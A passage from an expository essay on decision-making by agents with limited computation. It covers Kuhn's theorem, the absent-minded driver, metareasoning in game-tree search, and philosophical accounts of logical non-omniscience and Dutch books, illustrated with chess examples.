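Someone who only cares about the average can ignore how the envelopes' contents are related. Someone who needs $1 for the bus home would want the contents to be independent, while someone who needs $2 would want them to be identical. The marginals are the same in both cases, so neither person can work out their chances from the marginals alone.

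Even so, neither person needs the full joint distribution. The variance of a total depends only on the variance of each reward and on how each pair of rewards varies together. With 80 rewards there are 3,160 pairs, whereas if each reward is 0 or 1, there are about 10<sup>24</sup> possible combinations.

The chance of reaching a threshold depends on the distribution of the total, which for 80 such rewards consists of 81 probabilities. To maximise that chance, you can add the running total to the state and give a single reward of 1 at the end if the total is high enough. The Bellman equation still works, with at most 81 times as many states. Similarly, a chess player who needs to win in the last round to take the title may reject a safe drawing move that he would play if a draw were enough.

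A few goals depend on the whole sequence of actions. Some tournaments award a brilliancy prize for the most beautiful game, and a player trying to win one would have to think about how his early and late moves fit together.

### Random plans and random steps

In games against an opponent, it can help to be unpredictable. A player could list every complete plan, meaning a choice for every decision point he might reach, and pick one at random before the game. Or he could make a separate random choice at each decision point as he reaches it. With 20 two-way decision points, he has 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 complete plans, each of which might need its own probability, whereas separate choices need only 20 probabilities.

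The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can replace any random choice among whole plans with separate random choices at each decision point, without changing the probability of any outcome, whatever the other players do. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) say that a player has perfect recall if he must have passed through the same decision points and taken the same actions to reach any two situations he can't tell apart.

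The conversion uses the chain rule. At each decision point, the probability of an action is the probability that the randomly chosen plan includes it, given that the plan includes the player's earlier actions leading to that point. Suppose a player must go left or right twice, and tosses a coin to choose between "left both times" and "right both times". He can get the same result by going left with probability 0.5 the first time and then repeating his choice. If he forgets his first choice, his probability of going left the second time can't depend on it, so he can guarantee that his choices match only by always going left or always going right.

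The 20 probabilities leave out some information about the plans, such as whether a plan that goes left in one branch of the game also goes left in another. This doesn't affect the outcome, because the player never visits both branches in the same game. But the theorem doesn't make the 20 probabilities easy to find. A player who starts with a million weighted plans may have to add up the weights of many plans to find each probability, as with the hidden plans earlier. He avoids that work if he chooses the 20 probabilities directly.

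Perfect recall also lets a player choosing alone solve his problem one piece at a time. Piccione and Rubinstein note that his plan is then optimal if he can't improve it by changing his action at any single decision point. This fails for a forgetful player. Suppose he gets 1 for going left twice, 2 for going right twice and 0 otherwise, and doesn't remember his first choice when he makes the second. If he plans to go left twice, changing either choice alone reduces his payoff from 1 to 0, so checking one choice at a time would miss the better plan of going right twice.

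### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also make separate random choices better than any random choice among plans. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a man driving home at night has to take the second exit from a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. Home is worth 4, and a motel at the end of the road is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

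He has only two fixed plans because he must do the same thing at both exits. If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first one and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. Choosing between these plans at random can't give him more than 1 on average, because neither ever takes him home. But if he tosses a coin at every exit, he gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his average payoff is

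4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>2</sup> = 4*p* − 3*p*<sup>2</sup>.

The best value of *p* is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

The example became famous because the driver seems to have a reason to change his mind on the road. When he reaches an exit, he must consider which one it is. Under the best plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he gives the first a probability of 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now picks a new probability of exiting, to use here and at any later exit, the best choice is 2/3 instead of 1/3. But he knew all along that he would reach an exit, and if he followed this reasoning every night, his average payoff would fall to 1.

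Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations differ between planning and acting, but that there is no paradox. The conflict disappears if the driver treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, an approach Piccione and Rubinstein discuss in their original paper. If he exits there with probability 1/3, exiting now gives him 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives him 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* instead rejects the set-up, arguing that we can and should describe decision problems so that a person never faces the same decision point twice on one path.

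Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about the right resolution, although they thought committing to the best advance plan was obviously the right rule. They also pointed out that the driver might remember every junction he has passed perfectly and still be unable to infer that this is the seventeenth. A bounded agent with a perfect memory can therefore lack perfect recall in Kuhn's sense, because it can't work out everything its memories imply.

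### Partial plans and replanning

In chess, even the value function cannot be computed in practice, because there are far too many positions to evaluate, so a bounded agent must choose moves without it.

People usually plan only part of what they will do. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that plans are useful to agents with limited time partly because they are incomplete. Someone who decides on Monday to fly to Boston on Friday can leave the route to the airport until later. The plan still guides his thinking, since he has to work out how to get to the airport and can't schedule lunch at home on Friday. It also lets other people rely on his being in Boston.

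A traveller with a partial plan only has to be confident that he will be able to fill in the details, the same kind of confidence Yudkowsky had in his friend's drive to the airport. Unlike the lifelong policy that Savage thought ridiculous, a partial plan doesn't require a choice for every contingency or a probability for every way the trip might go.

Another approach is to replan after every step. A chess program can search a few moves ahead, estimate the value of the positions it reaches, play the best first move, and search again after the opponent replies. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking four single moves ahead produces 810,000 sequences. Doing this 40 times in a game produces about 32 million sequences, compared with Shannon's estimate of 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. The program doesn't need probabilities for whole games, but it relies on its estimates of the positions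 where the search stops, like a player using one of Savage's small worlds.

Constant replanning can also waste effort when the estimates are unreliable. If two attacks look about equally good and each takes three moves to prepare, a player who reconsiders the plan at every move may keep switching and finish neither. Bratman thought agents should keep their plans fairly stable for this sort of reason, and reconsider them only when doing so seems worth the effort.

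### Probabilities that change through thinking

A player who replans also has to decide how long to think. The British statistician I. J. Good approached this question by assigning chess positions what he called evolving probabilities, which can change as a player analyses a position without receiving new information about the board.

For example, a player may first give a queen sacrifice a 0.2 chance of winning. After ten minutes he finds that the obvious defence fails and raises this to 0.5, and after another ten he sees a forced checkmate and raises it to 1. A coherent player would have given the checkmate probability 1 from the start, but the changing probabilities can still be sensible. If the player expects ten minutes' analysis to leave him at 0.5 with probability 0.4 and at 0 with probability 0.6, his estimate now should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2. If it were higher or lower, he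 could improve it before doing any analysis.

He can use the same numbers to decide whether to do the analysis. Suppose he also has a solid move that wins 40% of the time. Without the analysis, he plays the solid move. With it, he switches to the sacrifice if its chance of winning rises to 0.5, which is 0.1 better than the solid move. This happens with probability 0.4, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. He should do the analysis if using ten minutes of his clock lowers his chance of winning by less than that. If the analysis could raise the sacrifice's chance to at most 0.3, it would not help him, because he would play the solid move whatever he found.

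More generally, let α be the value of the best move so far, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a computation will change the value of some other move to *x*. The expected gain from the computation is

Σ<sub>*x* > α</sub> *p*(*x*) × (*x* − α).

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a search program for the board game Othello built on this idea. The program repeatedly takes the search step with the highest expected gain after subtracting a penalty for the time it takes. When no step's expected gain exceeds its penalty, the program plays the best move it has found. It beat a program that evaluated positions in the same way but used alpha-beta search, a standard method that stops examining a move once the move clearly can't be the best.

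Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (first published in 1990), improved the program by letting it examine the opponent's replies one at a time. To decide whether to examine another reply, the program needs a probability distribution for the worst reply it hasn't yet examined. If there are four such replies and each has a 20% chance of refuting the move, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59%. This calculation treats the replies as independent once their common distribution is known. Russell accepted this simplification because the results were good enough without a more detailed model.

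Russell's new program won six of eight games against alpha-beta searching six moves deep, and examined 76,371 positions compared with alpha-beta's 4,640,323. Against alpha-beta searching two moves deep, each program won eight games, and Russell's examined about a fifth as many positions. These are very small samples, and the counts don't include the effort of deciding which positions to examine.

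### When to stop thinking

Both programs evaluate each search step as if it were the last one before the move. Russell and Wefald themselves showed that this assumption does not hold in general. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, explain that it tends to make a program stop searching too early, because changing the choice of move often takes more than one computation.

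One of their examples has two options. The first succeeds with probability 1/2. The second succeeds with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and these two values are equally likely. You can simulate the second option as often as you like before choosing, but each simulation slightly reduces your total utility.

Suppose the first simulation succeeds. The second option's estimated chance is then 5/9, about 0.56. Another success would raise it to 0.6, and a failure would lower it to 0.5, equal to the first option's. You could still choose the second option either way, so one more simulation can't improve your choice, and the one-step rule stops simulating. But two failures in a row would make you switch to the first option, so it may be worth planning more than one simulation ahead.

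If each simulation carries a penalty of 0.005, the best policy is to keep simulating until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and gives a success rate of 0.55, or 0.532 after penalties. The one-step rule runs one simulation and gets 0.523 after the penalty, while choosing without simulating gets 0.5.

The best policy has no upper limit on the number of simulations. Whenever successes and failures are equal, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be equal again two simulations later. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, but the chance is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3.) But only about one run in 3,300 would reach twenty simulations without a decision.

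Hay and colleagues treat the choice of computations as the kind of decision problem that Bellman's method solves. The state is the list of results so far, and the actions are to run another computation or to stop and choose an option. If each computation lowers utility by *c*, a policy's value is the expected value of the option it finally chooses minus *c* times the expected number of computations. They prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. For example, if knowing the exact outcome of every option would be worth 0.1 and *c* is 0.001, the best policy runs at most 100 computations on average.

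So the agent also needs a value function for its own thinking, and finding that function takes computation too. This is manageable in some simple cases. Hay and colleagues prove, for example, that when an agent chooses between one option with a known success rate and another it knows nothing about, the best policy never uses more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations. In harder problems, an agent may have to use a rough stopping rule, such as the one-step rule, despite its faults.

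### Probabilities for the values of positions

An agent could keep probabilities for the value of every position in the game tree, rather than estimating only a few moves. *Coherent Inference on Optimal Play in Game Trees* (Hennig, Stern and Graepel, 2010) describes a way to do this without listing the positions. The result of perfect play follows from the rules, but the method treats it as uncertain and uses rollouts to update its probabilities.

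Each position has a hidden score, which represents how far ahead one player is if both sides move at random. Each move adds a random change to the score, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. The player wins if the final score is positive and loses if it is negative. A player who is 3 ahead wins 84% of the time with nine random moves left, but only 69% of the time with 36 left, because the score has longer to drift.

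Each position also has a value under perfect play. The value of a finished game is its score. The value of any earlier position is the highest value among the positions one move later if it is the first player's turn, and the lowest if it is his opponent's.

A rollout shows only who won and how many moves it took, but this is evidence about the score of the position where it began. It is also evidence about related positions, because the score after any move is the starting score plus a change. Suppose the starting score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each move adds an independent change with the same mean and variance. If you learned that the score after one move was 2, you would raise your estimate of the score after any other move from 0 to 1. UCT, a popular search method that uses average rollout results to decide which branches to explore, doesn't pass information between alternative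 moves in this way.

The method estimates a position's value under perfect play by adding the position's score to the improvement that good play should bring over the rest of the game. In the unexplored part of the tree, the distribution of this improvement depends only on the number of moves left and the number of options at each move, so the program can calculate it once, before the search begins. For a tree the size of Go's, with about 10<sup>400</sup> positions, this calculation took about two minutes on a desktop computer of the time.

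The method is approximate because the highest of several normally distributed quantities isn't normally distributed. Hennig and colleagues replace the true distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and variance, and repeat this at every level of the tree. They also replace the distribution of a score after a win or loss with a normal one. The program stores distributions only for the part of the tree it has explored, so its joint distribution over the values of all positions is only implied. From the stored distributions, it can calculate one for any other position in time proportional to that position's depth.

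"Coherent" in the title means these beliefs are consistent with one another within the model. They aren't coherent in the strict sense, since the model can assign a 70% chance of winning to a position that is a forced loss under the rules.

Hennig and colleagues checked the model on one randomly chosen game of Go on a 9 × 9 board. They ran 1,000 rollouts from each legal move at each stage and found that the scores were close to normally distributed around the previous position's score. When the rollouts used a more skilful policy, extreme changes became more common, but the fit was still fairly good. The approximations for perfect play also matched the exact values well in 1,000 artificial game trees built according to the model. In 500 trees built according to different rules, the program misjudged slightly more positions as wins or losses.

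In tests on artificial trees, however, the method rarely chose moves much better than plain UCT did, and its performance depended heavily on how it decided which branches to explore. Hennig and colleagues concluded that keeping a full set of probabilities doesn't necessarily help a program find the best next move. They wanted the probabilities mainly as training data, so that another program could learn to judge positions from their visible features without searching the tree.

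## Is it irrational to miss the consequences of one's own beliefs?

The best-known argument that it is irrational relies on bets. Suppose an onlooker watching Kasparov play Black gives a probability of 0.6 that Kasparov's next move will be a knight check, and 0.4 that White's next move will be with his king. The onlooker thinks White might answer the check by taking the knight with a bishop. But the bishop is shielding White's king from a black rook, so it can't legally move. No other piece can take the knight, and nothing can block a knight's check, so White has to move his king if Kasparov gives check.

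A coherent onlooker would think the king move at least as likely as the check, because the check implies it. This onlooker doesn't, so a bookmaker can sell him a ticket on the check for 0.60 and buy one on the king move from him for 0.40. Each ticket pays 1.

| Knight check? | King move? | Onlooker's probability | Onlooker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| yes | no | 0.3 | +0.80 |
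| no | yes | 0.1 | −1.20 |
| no | no | 0.3 | −0.20 |

By his own probabilities, he breaks even on average. But the rules exclude the second row, the only one in which he makes money, and he loses at least 0.20 in each of the others. He already knew the rules and could see the position, so he could have avoided the loss without learning anything more about either player. Defenders of the argument conclude that something was wrong with his beliefs before anyone offered him a bet.

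In the 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, one reader suggested that Dutch book arguments are no longer convincing when other people may know more than you do. The reader said that you can then protect yourself only by refusing to trade at prices between a lower and an upper limit. Another participant replied that someone who does this also passes up combinations of bets that are sure to win. On this view, no real agent has enough computing power to be an ideal Bayesian (a reasoner with coherent probabilities who updates them on evidence), but anyone who falls short loses something, even if they can't help it. A third answered that the ideal Bayesian loses something too, because the computing takes energy.

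People can miss real gains by missing the consequences of their own beliefs. If someone offers tickets for and against the knight check at 0.45 each, buying both costs 0.90 and returns 1. A person who will pay at most 0.40 for either ticket, and considers each offer separately, will refuse both. He does worse than a reasoner who can compute without time or effort, but it doesn't follow that a person whose computing takes time and effort has made a mistake.

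### Does the bookmaker have to compute too?

The bookmaker can't exploit the onlooker until he has noticed that the bishop can't move. If a conflict between someone's beliefs is as hard for other people to find as it is for him, nobody is in a position to profit from it. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, builds a model of fair bets on unproved mathematical statements along these lines, and discusses arbitrage, or riskless profit, among traders with limited computing resources. (Logical induction turns a limit on bookmakers into a formal standard for beliefs.)

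This defence doesn't excuse the onlooker, since anyone who looks at the bishop for a few seconds can see the problem. It also doesn't help in an example from *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021). An associate of Professor Moriarty offers John Watson a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. The sentence joins "it is sunny" and "it is windy" with nine ands, ors and nots. It simplifies to the claim that it is sunny, it is windy, and it isn't both, which is a contradiction. If Watson gives the sentence any probability above 0.05, the ticket looks worth buying.

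Moriarty hopes Watson will decide quickly. Elga and Rayo think it would be too demanding to require Watson to see the contradiction at once, but he can also think it over, and in their story he does and declines the bet. He has only four combinations of sunny and windy to check, so a minute's work would save him £5. If he had bought the ticket without checking them, the difficulty of the computation would have been a poor excuse.

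In other cases, the bookmaker's computation is easy and the bettor's is practically impossible. Suppose a bookmaker multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, shows you the product, and sells tickets on the last digit of the smaller prime. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so you price each ticket at 0.25. The bookmaker knows the answer and sells you only losing tickets, so you lose every time even though your price was reasonable. Your mistake was to trade with the person who chose the question, just as it would be if he had peeked at a face-down card. The reader who blamed unequal information was right about cases like this one.

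So a guaranteed loss is good evidence of irrationality if the bettor could easily have found the conflict, but much weaker evidence if only the bookmaker could.

### Savage's bettor and Hacking's possibilities

Savage himself observed in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967) that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with his theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

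The theory doesn't even give the bettor a reason to compute the digit, because it represents the bettor as already certain of it. Elga and Rayo show how odd this is with another story about Watson. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon, and only seconds remain. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously Watson may look at the note. But a coherent Watson would assign the right answer probability 1 without looking, so reading the note would take slight effort and gain him nothing.

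The replies to Savage try to keep some of the constraints imposed by the axioms that cause the trouble. Dropping those axioms would be the simplest remedy, but it would let people assign any probabilities they like to logical claims, and someone who understands the word "and" shouldn't think it more likely to be sunny and windy than to be sunny.

Ian Hacking, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), counted a proposition as possible for a person until the person knows that it is false. The axiom that gives logical truths probability 1 then covers only those the person knows to be true, and the person has to add the probabilities of two propositions only if they know that the propositions exclude each other. Hacking didn't assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. Someone can know one fact, know that it implies a second, and know how to draw the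 conclusion, without having drawn it.

On this approach, the onlooker has done nothing wrong so far. All four rows of his table are possible for him, and his probabilities for them add up to 1. A weak player may likewise give a queen sacrifice a 20% chance of working when it forces mate. He may also expect to lose to Kasparov and beat RYK, as long as he hasn't worked out that his odds on the moves imply equal chances against both.

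Suppose the onlooker notices that the bishop can't move. He could strike out the second row and divide the other three probabilities by their total, 0.7. His probability for the knight check would then fall from 0.6 to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. But it should rise, because a check is usually a better move if White can't answer it by taking the knight, and Kasparov will have seen that White can't.

### Garber's extra proposition

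To get this right, he must already have an opinion about whether the check forces a king move and how that bears on what Kasparov will do. Garber proposed in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) treating such claims as propositions in their own right, with probabilities between 0 and 1.

Garber was answering a problem about scientific evidence that the philosopher Clark Glymour had posed. In 1915, Einstein argued for his new field equations by showing that they explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1. Conditioning on something with probability 1 changes no other probabilities, so it seems that the orbit couldn't have supported Einstein's theory.

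Garber replied that Einstein had learned something new, which was that the theory implied the orbit. Let *h* be a hypothesis, *e* evidence known for certain, and "*h* entails *e*" a further proposition. In Garber's numerical example, *h* has probability 0.4, "*h* entails *e*" has probability 0.4, and both are true with probability 0.3. Someone who learns the entailment should raise the probability of *h* to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

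Garber keeps the probability axioms but changes the list of possible states of the world to which they apply. He compared the usual aim, a single language for stating everything in science, to building a scientific robot. He wanted something more like a pocket calculator, into which a person enters only the propositions relevant to the problem at hand. The calculator treats "*h* entails *e*" as a single unit with no internal structure, so it doesn't detect that the claim is necessarily true or necessarily false.

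Garber did add one requirement to give the word "entails" some of its meaning. For any propositions *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B* and "*A* entails *B*") = P(*A* and "*A* entails *B*").

If *A* is true and entails *B*, then *B* must be true. Garber proved that even with this requirement, nearly all claims of entailment can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

The onlooker can now divide each row of his table according to whether the check forces a king move.

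| | The check forces a king move | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then a king move | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Check, then another move | 0 | 0.30 |
| No check, then a king move | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| No check, then another move | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The zero comes from Garber's requirement. When the onlooker notices that the bishop can't move, he keeps the left column and divides each entry by the column's total, 0.40. The probability of the check rises from 0.6 to 0.28/0.40 = 0.7, and the probability of the king move rises from 0.4 to 0.31/0.40 = 0.775. His beliefs no longer conflict, and both have moved in the right direction.

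Garber considered a rival approach, in which a person who learns that *A* entails *B* sets the probability of *B* given *A* to 1 and then restores coherence however he can. This approach allows too many choices. The onlooker begins with 0.6 for the check and 0.3 for the check followed by a king move, and has to make the two equal. He could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.6, or raise both to 0.8. Garber also objected to Hacking's proposal to make coherence depend on what a person knows about logic. He thought this proposal would preserve too little of the mathematics of probability and would bring in the contested notion of knowledge.

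Garber's own approach also requires very little. The onlooker could see the bishop, understand why it can't move, and still give "the check forces a king move" a probability of 0.4 without breaking any of Garber's rules. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style* that solutions of this kind have serious internal difficulties and can't solve the problem of old evidence. He thinks an ordinary Bayesian solution is available. Glymour agreed with Garber that discovering a logical connection is what matters, but thought the interesting question was what the connection consists of. He considered the change in someone's degree of belief a by-product.

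Garber also made a more general point that doesn't depend on his formal system. He thought it absurd to call a person irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above a million when nobody calls him irrational for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Unlike the number of volumes, the prime can be found by calculation alone. It is 1,000,003, but few people have a reason to confirm this by hand, which might require dividing it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000.

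### Coherence over a short list

Haim Gaifman stated the strict form of coherence in 1964. His *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) proposes a weaker form, which requires coherence only over a limited set of sentences. It drops the usual assumption that anyone with probabilities for *A* and *B* also has them for "*A* and *B*", "*A* or *B*" and every longer combination.

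His reply fits Yudkowsky's description of himself best. A weak player's list might contain a sentence for each of Kasparov's possible next moves and one saying that Kasparov will win, but none describing whole games. Nothing on the list then connects the odds on the moves to the forecast of the result, so the player can hold both. The weakness of this reply is that the player could avoid almost any conflict by leaving the sentences that would reveal it off his list.

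A longer list puts more constraints on the player's probabilities. Elga and Rayo prove that any rule requiring someone's probabilities to respect every obvious implication also requires them to respect some that aren't obvious. For example, a proof might have 40 easy steps, with each line implying the next. If no line gets a lower probability than the one before it, the last line can't get a lower probability than the first. So if the player is certain of the position and the rules, and has all 40 lines on his list, he must be certain of the conclusion.

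Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane compared these repairs with de Finetti's theory in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). De Finetti's theory already lets people leave some combinations of events unassessed, so allowing this adds little for someone who accepts the theory. The trouble comes from pricing the mathematical claim itself, because in de Finetti's theory the only coherent price for a fixed number is the number itself. Suppose a remote digit of pi is 7, and a bettor who doesn't know this sells a ticket for $4.50 that pays the digit in dollars. The ticket pays $7 in every possible state of the world, so he is certain to lose $2.50.

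Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, list a second existing strategy, which they trace to I. J. Good. Good imagined a "statistician's stooge", a helper who withholds some of the evidence from the statistician. If you knew only that someone had picked a digit of pi, a 10% probability that it is a 7 would be coherent. But you know which digit you are betting on, so you can keep your 10% only by ignoring that knowledge. This violates the principle of total evidence, which requires people to use everything they know.

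### Impossible worlds, separate stores and failed retrieval

Even if the onlooker's probabilities are permissible, there is still the question of what exactly he failed to do.

One answer is to take his first table literally. He then gives a probability of 0.3 to an impossible world in which White answers the check without moving the king, although moving the king is the only legal reply. Someone who expects Kasparov to win but can't say how would be doing the same thing on a larger scale. As the comparison with RYK showed, any joint distribution over games and results that reproduces this person's forecasts must give some probability to combinations that the rules exclude. The person can have such a distribution if we allow impossible worlds.

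The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds this unconvincing. In *Logical omniscience*, he imagines making a move that allows his opponent to checkmate him in two. If he had thought it possible that the move was safe, he asks, what would that possibility have been like? The opponent's bishop might have been unable to move to the key square, or it might have been able to but posed no threat there, and he believed neither. The onlooker would also have agreed, if asked, that players may not expose their own king to a rook.

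A defender of impossible worlds could reply that they are only a bookkeeping device. The second row of the table correctly predicts that the onlooker would pay up to 0.30 for a ticket that can't win, but it doesn't explain why one remark about the bishop would change his mind.

Elga and Rayo explain how people can miss the consequences of their own beliefs by developing an idea from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, that a person's information may be available for one task and unavailable for another. Suppose two people are trying to complete an English word that ends in MT. Both can spell "dreamt" and would agree that it ends in MT if asked, but only one of them thinks of it while looking at the blanks.

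They represent such a person with an "access table", which pairs each kind of situation with its own probability function. Each function is coherent, but different functions may disagree. The person acts on the function paired with his current situation. For the weak chess player, part of the table might look like this.

| What he is considering | What he has access to |
|---|---|
| Kasparov's next move in a given position | rough odds on each legal move |
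| Who will win against Kasparov | Kasparov's record, and a 99% chance that he wins |
| Who will win against RYK | how RYK chooses moves, and a 5% chance that it wins |

On this account, Yudkowsky's player has several joint distributions, because each row stands for a complete set of coherent probabilities. The row he uses to predict the result implies odds on the moves that differ from the odds he gives when someone shows him a position. He never has to reconcile the two because he never uses both rows at once.

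Elga and Rayo require that when a person has certain sentences in mind, the matching row respect the obvious logical relations among them. As he thinks, he attends to different sentences, and what he finds out at each step becomes available in every row. Watson works through Moriarty's sentence this way, a small part at a time, until every row gives it probability 0. Even this requirement is demanding, as an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Sinan Dogramaci shows. A poker player gives the next card a 4/52 chance of being an ace, 13/52 of being a heart and 1/52 of being both. If he has "ace" and "heart" in mind, he must give "ace or heart" exactly 16/52, though many sensible people would need a moment to work that out.

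It is also hard to say what the information is. Every function in the table covers only possible worlds, and Moriarty's sentence, with its ordinary meaning, isn't true in any of them. To represent Watson's uncertainty, Elga and Rayo use worlds in which words such as "and" have different meanings. They consider the objection that this turns ignorance of logic or mathematics into ignorance of language. They reply that what someone believes depends on his whole table, and that no single row has to contain the mistaken belief.

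Schwarz prefers stored fragments to impossible worlds but thinks they are still too crude, because a player can typically combine two or three relevant facts and act on them, yet fail with seven or eight. In Elga and Rayo's model of Watson, the result of each step stays available, so eight steps take longer than two but are no less reliable. They assume perfect memory for simplicity and say the model could do without it. A version in which Watson forgot earlier steps would come closer to what Schwarz describes.

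Schwarz's own view is that the poor player has all the information he needs but can't get at it in a usable form. You could explain the mate in two by pointing out that the bishop can go here, that the opponent must then do one of two things, and that each allows a certain reply. The player already knew all of those facts. Schwarz gives a similar example, in which he explains to his ten-year-old daughter why a two-digit number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The number with digits *a* and *b* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*), and 9*a* is always divisible by 3. She couldn't have said of any step that she hadn't known it.

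This account describes the onlooker and his bishop very well, but it is less clear that it describes the player who expects Kasparov to win and can't say how. To see why a six-move sacrifice works, he might have to examine thousands of positions he has never considered. He has the answer only in the sense that anyone who can define pi has its 87,653rd digit. Schwarz allows that converting information from one format to another may be too hard, and if that includes long calculations, his account covers both cases. But then "access" covers everything from remembering a pin to solving chess. These take very different amounts of computation, which is what matters for deciding whether to blame someone. Schwarz doubts that there has to be a neat general theory of these failures, which may depend on how a particular mind stores and finds things.

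### How incoherent is too incoherent?

Savage's bettor and Moriarty's victim are both incoherent, and it would be useful to measure how incoherent each is. Seidenfeld and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty about logic and mathematics by a "rate of incoherence", an idea they first published in 1999. The rate is the loss a bookmaker can guarantee, relative to the size of the bets he needs to guarantee it.

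One way to measure the size of the inconsistency is to divide the sure loss by the sum of the most the onlooker could lose on each bet separately. He could lose 0.60 on the ticket he buys and 0.60 on the one he sells, so his sure loss of 0.20 is about 17% of the 1.20 at risk. If he had given the check a probability of 0.41 instead of 0.6, his sure loss would be 0.01 out of 1.01, or about 1%.

Thinking in degrees also weakens the force of Elga and Rayo's chain. Suppose a player is 90% sure of the first line of a 40-step argument and his confidence drops by one percentage point at each step, so that he ends at 50%. A bookmaker who checks only neighbouring lines can guarantee a profit of just 0.01 on a pair of tickets, while one who knows that the first line implies the last can guarantee 0.40. The player's large incoherence is therefore confined to implications that aren't obvious.

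Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that people who will never be fully coherent can still benefit from becoming less incoherent. One benefit is accuracy. A standard way to score a set of probabilities is to square each one's distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and add the squares, with lower scores being better. The coherent pair closest to the onlooker's 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.5 and 0.5.

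| What happens | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and king move | 0.52 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| King move without the check | 0.72 | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.52 | 0.505 | 0.50 |

Moving halfway towards the nearest coherent pair improves his score whatever happens, and moving all the way improves it further. But he has to move in the right direction. Lowering both probabilities to 0.1 would make him coherent but give him a score of 1.62 if Kasparov gave the check.

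The onlooker has to know that the check forces a king move before he can tell which way to change his probabilities, and once he knows that, he can assign better ones than 0.5 and 0.5. The weak chess player has a harder problem. The easiest way for him to become more coherent is to lower his forecast for Kasparov, but that would make his bets worse, so becoming more coherent helps him only if he gives up the mistaken belief instead.

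Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* (2020), look instead at what a person can infer with the resources he has. Elga and Rayo describe this as a fragment-free alternative to their own theory, one that constrains how a person's probabilities change over time. A competent player need not have seen the mate in two, but he should be able to find it if he thinks long enough. By that standard the onlooker, who could find his mistake in one step, did worse than a player who misses a six-move combination.

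Richard Pettigrew's *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021) builds on Hacking's idea of what is possible for a person and adds an account of when it is irrational to remain ignorant of a logical fact. One test is whether finding out is worth the trouble. Elga and Rayo apply ordinary expected utility to this question by treating "think about this part of the sentence" as another action Watson can choose.

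The onlooker can decide whether to look at the bishop the way the chess player decided whether to analyse his queen sacrifice. Suppose someone offers to sell him, for 0.25, a ticket that pays 1 if Kasparov gives the check and White doesn't reply with his king. By his second table the ticket is worth 0.30, so buying it at once gains him 0.05 on average. If he looks first, he has a 0.4 chance of finding that the ticket is worthless and a 0.6 chance of finding that it is worth 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. He buys it only in the second case, so his average gain is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Looking at the bishop is therefore worth 0.10 to him. If the ticket pays $100, that is $10 for a few seconds' attention and he would be foolish not to look, but if it pays one cent he may as well guess.

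Pettigrew still thinks that logical omniscience is a requirement for ideal agents, who have no limits on computing or memory. Weighing effort against benefit gives a different answer for the weak player facing Kasparov than for the onlooker. To make his odds on the moves consistent with his forecast of the result, the player would have to become strong at chess, which takes years. He would gain protection from a bookmaker who had already done the calculation, but he can get the same protection simply by declining to bet.

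## How does logical induction assign probabilities before proofs are found?

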